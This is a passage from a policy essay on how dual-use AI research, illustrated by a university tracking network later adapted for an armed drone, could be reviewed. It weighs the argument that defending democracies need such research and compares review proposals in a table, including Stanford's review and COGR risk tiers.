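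The strongest moral objection is that democracies under attack need this research. Ukraine has used drones with AI against an invading army. If jamming cuts the pilot's radio link, a good tracker can still guide the drone to a tank, so delaying this research by a month may lead to the deaths of soldiers and civilians. Better target recognition might also spare some people whom a cruder weapon would hit. Biologists make a similar argument about preparedness. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports experts' fears that the new restrictions will leave the United States less ready for an outbreak.

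This is a strong argument against bans and long delays, and a strict civil clause does not address it. It is a weaker argument against review itself, since a defending army also needs to know when its tracker will fail. Sahoo and colleagues' sample rule would allow weapons under meaningful human control. The biology policy lets officials request a faster review of research that is critical to national security, if its potential benefits exceed its risks. An AI version would need a stricter test, because officials could describe almost any military project as critical to national security, and faster review would become the norm.

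### The earliest review of the test project

| Proposal | Earliest point at which it would catch the project | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Review by funder or partner | When the company takes on a defence customer or partner | Review of the drone, two years after the network's release |
| Review by stated purpose | When the company describes the drone as a weapon | The same |
| Broad technology list with audits, as in biology | The university's grant proposal | A full review, along with hundreds of similar projects |
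| Simmons-Edler and colleagues' definition | When the company adapts the network for the drone | Tests for AI-specific failures, though the pilot-controlled version might escape |
| Simmons-Edler and colleagues' review boards | Possibly before the university project starts | Unknown, because the paper gives the boards no rules |
| Institutional veto | When the group posts the network in a repository | Conditions on use, but probably no refusal |
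| Stanford's review | The university's grant proposal, before any money arrives | Questions about military use, then approval |
| COGR's risk tiers | The call for proposals, if the funder marks it as higher risk | A detailed assessment, or otherwise a standard statement |

If review were triggered by the stage of development, the projects reviewed would depend on which stage the funder chose. Review at the first prototype might include the university's camera drone, but reviewers would find no weapon on it. Waiting until the first armed prototype would limit review to the company's work.

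The repository's conditions might forbid using the network in autonomous weapons. To comply, a company would have to find another network or keep a pilot in control. If it ignored the licence instead, the group would probably never find out, because the drone's software is secret. Sahoo and colleagues accept that repositories can't stop people from copying and redistributing what they download.

Stanford's panel could require the group, as a condition of the grant, to publish, along with its code, the records of its footage, labels and errors that a weapons safety engineer would later want. These records would be useful whatever the company did. Keeping them would take a few days' work and would not restrict anyone.
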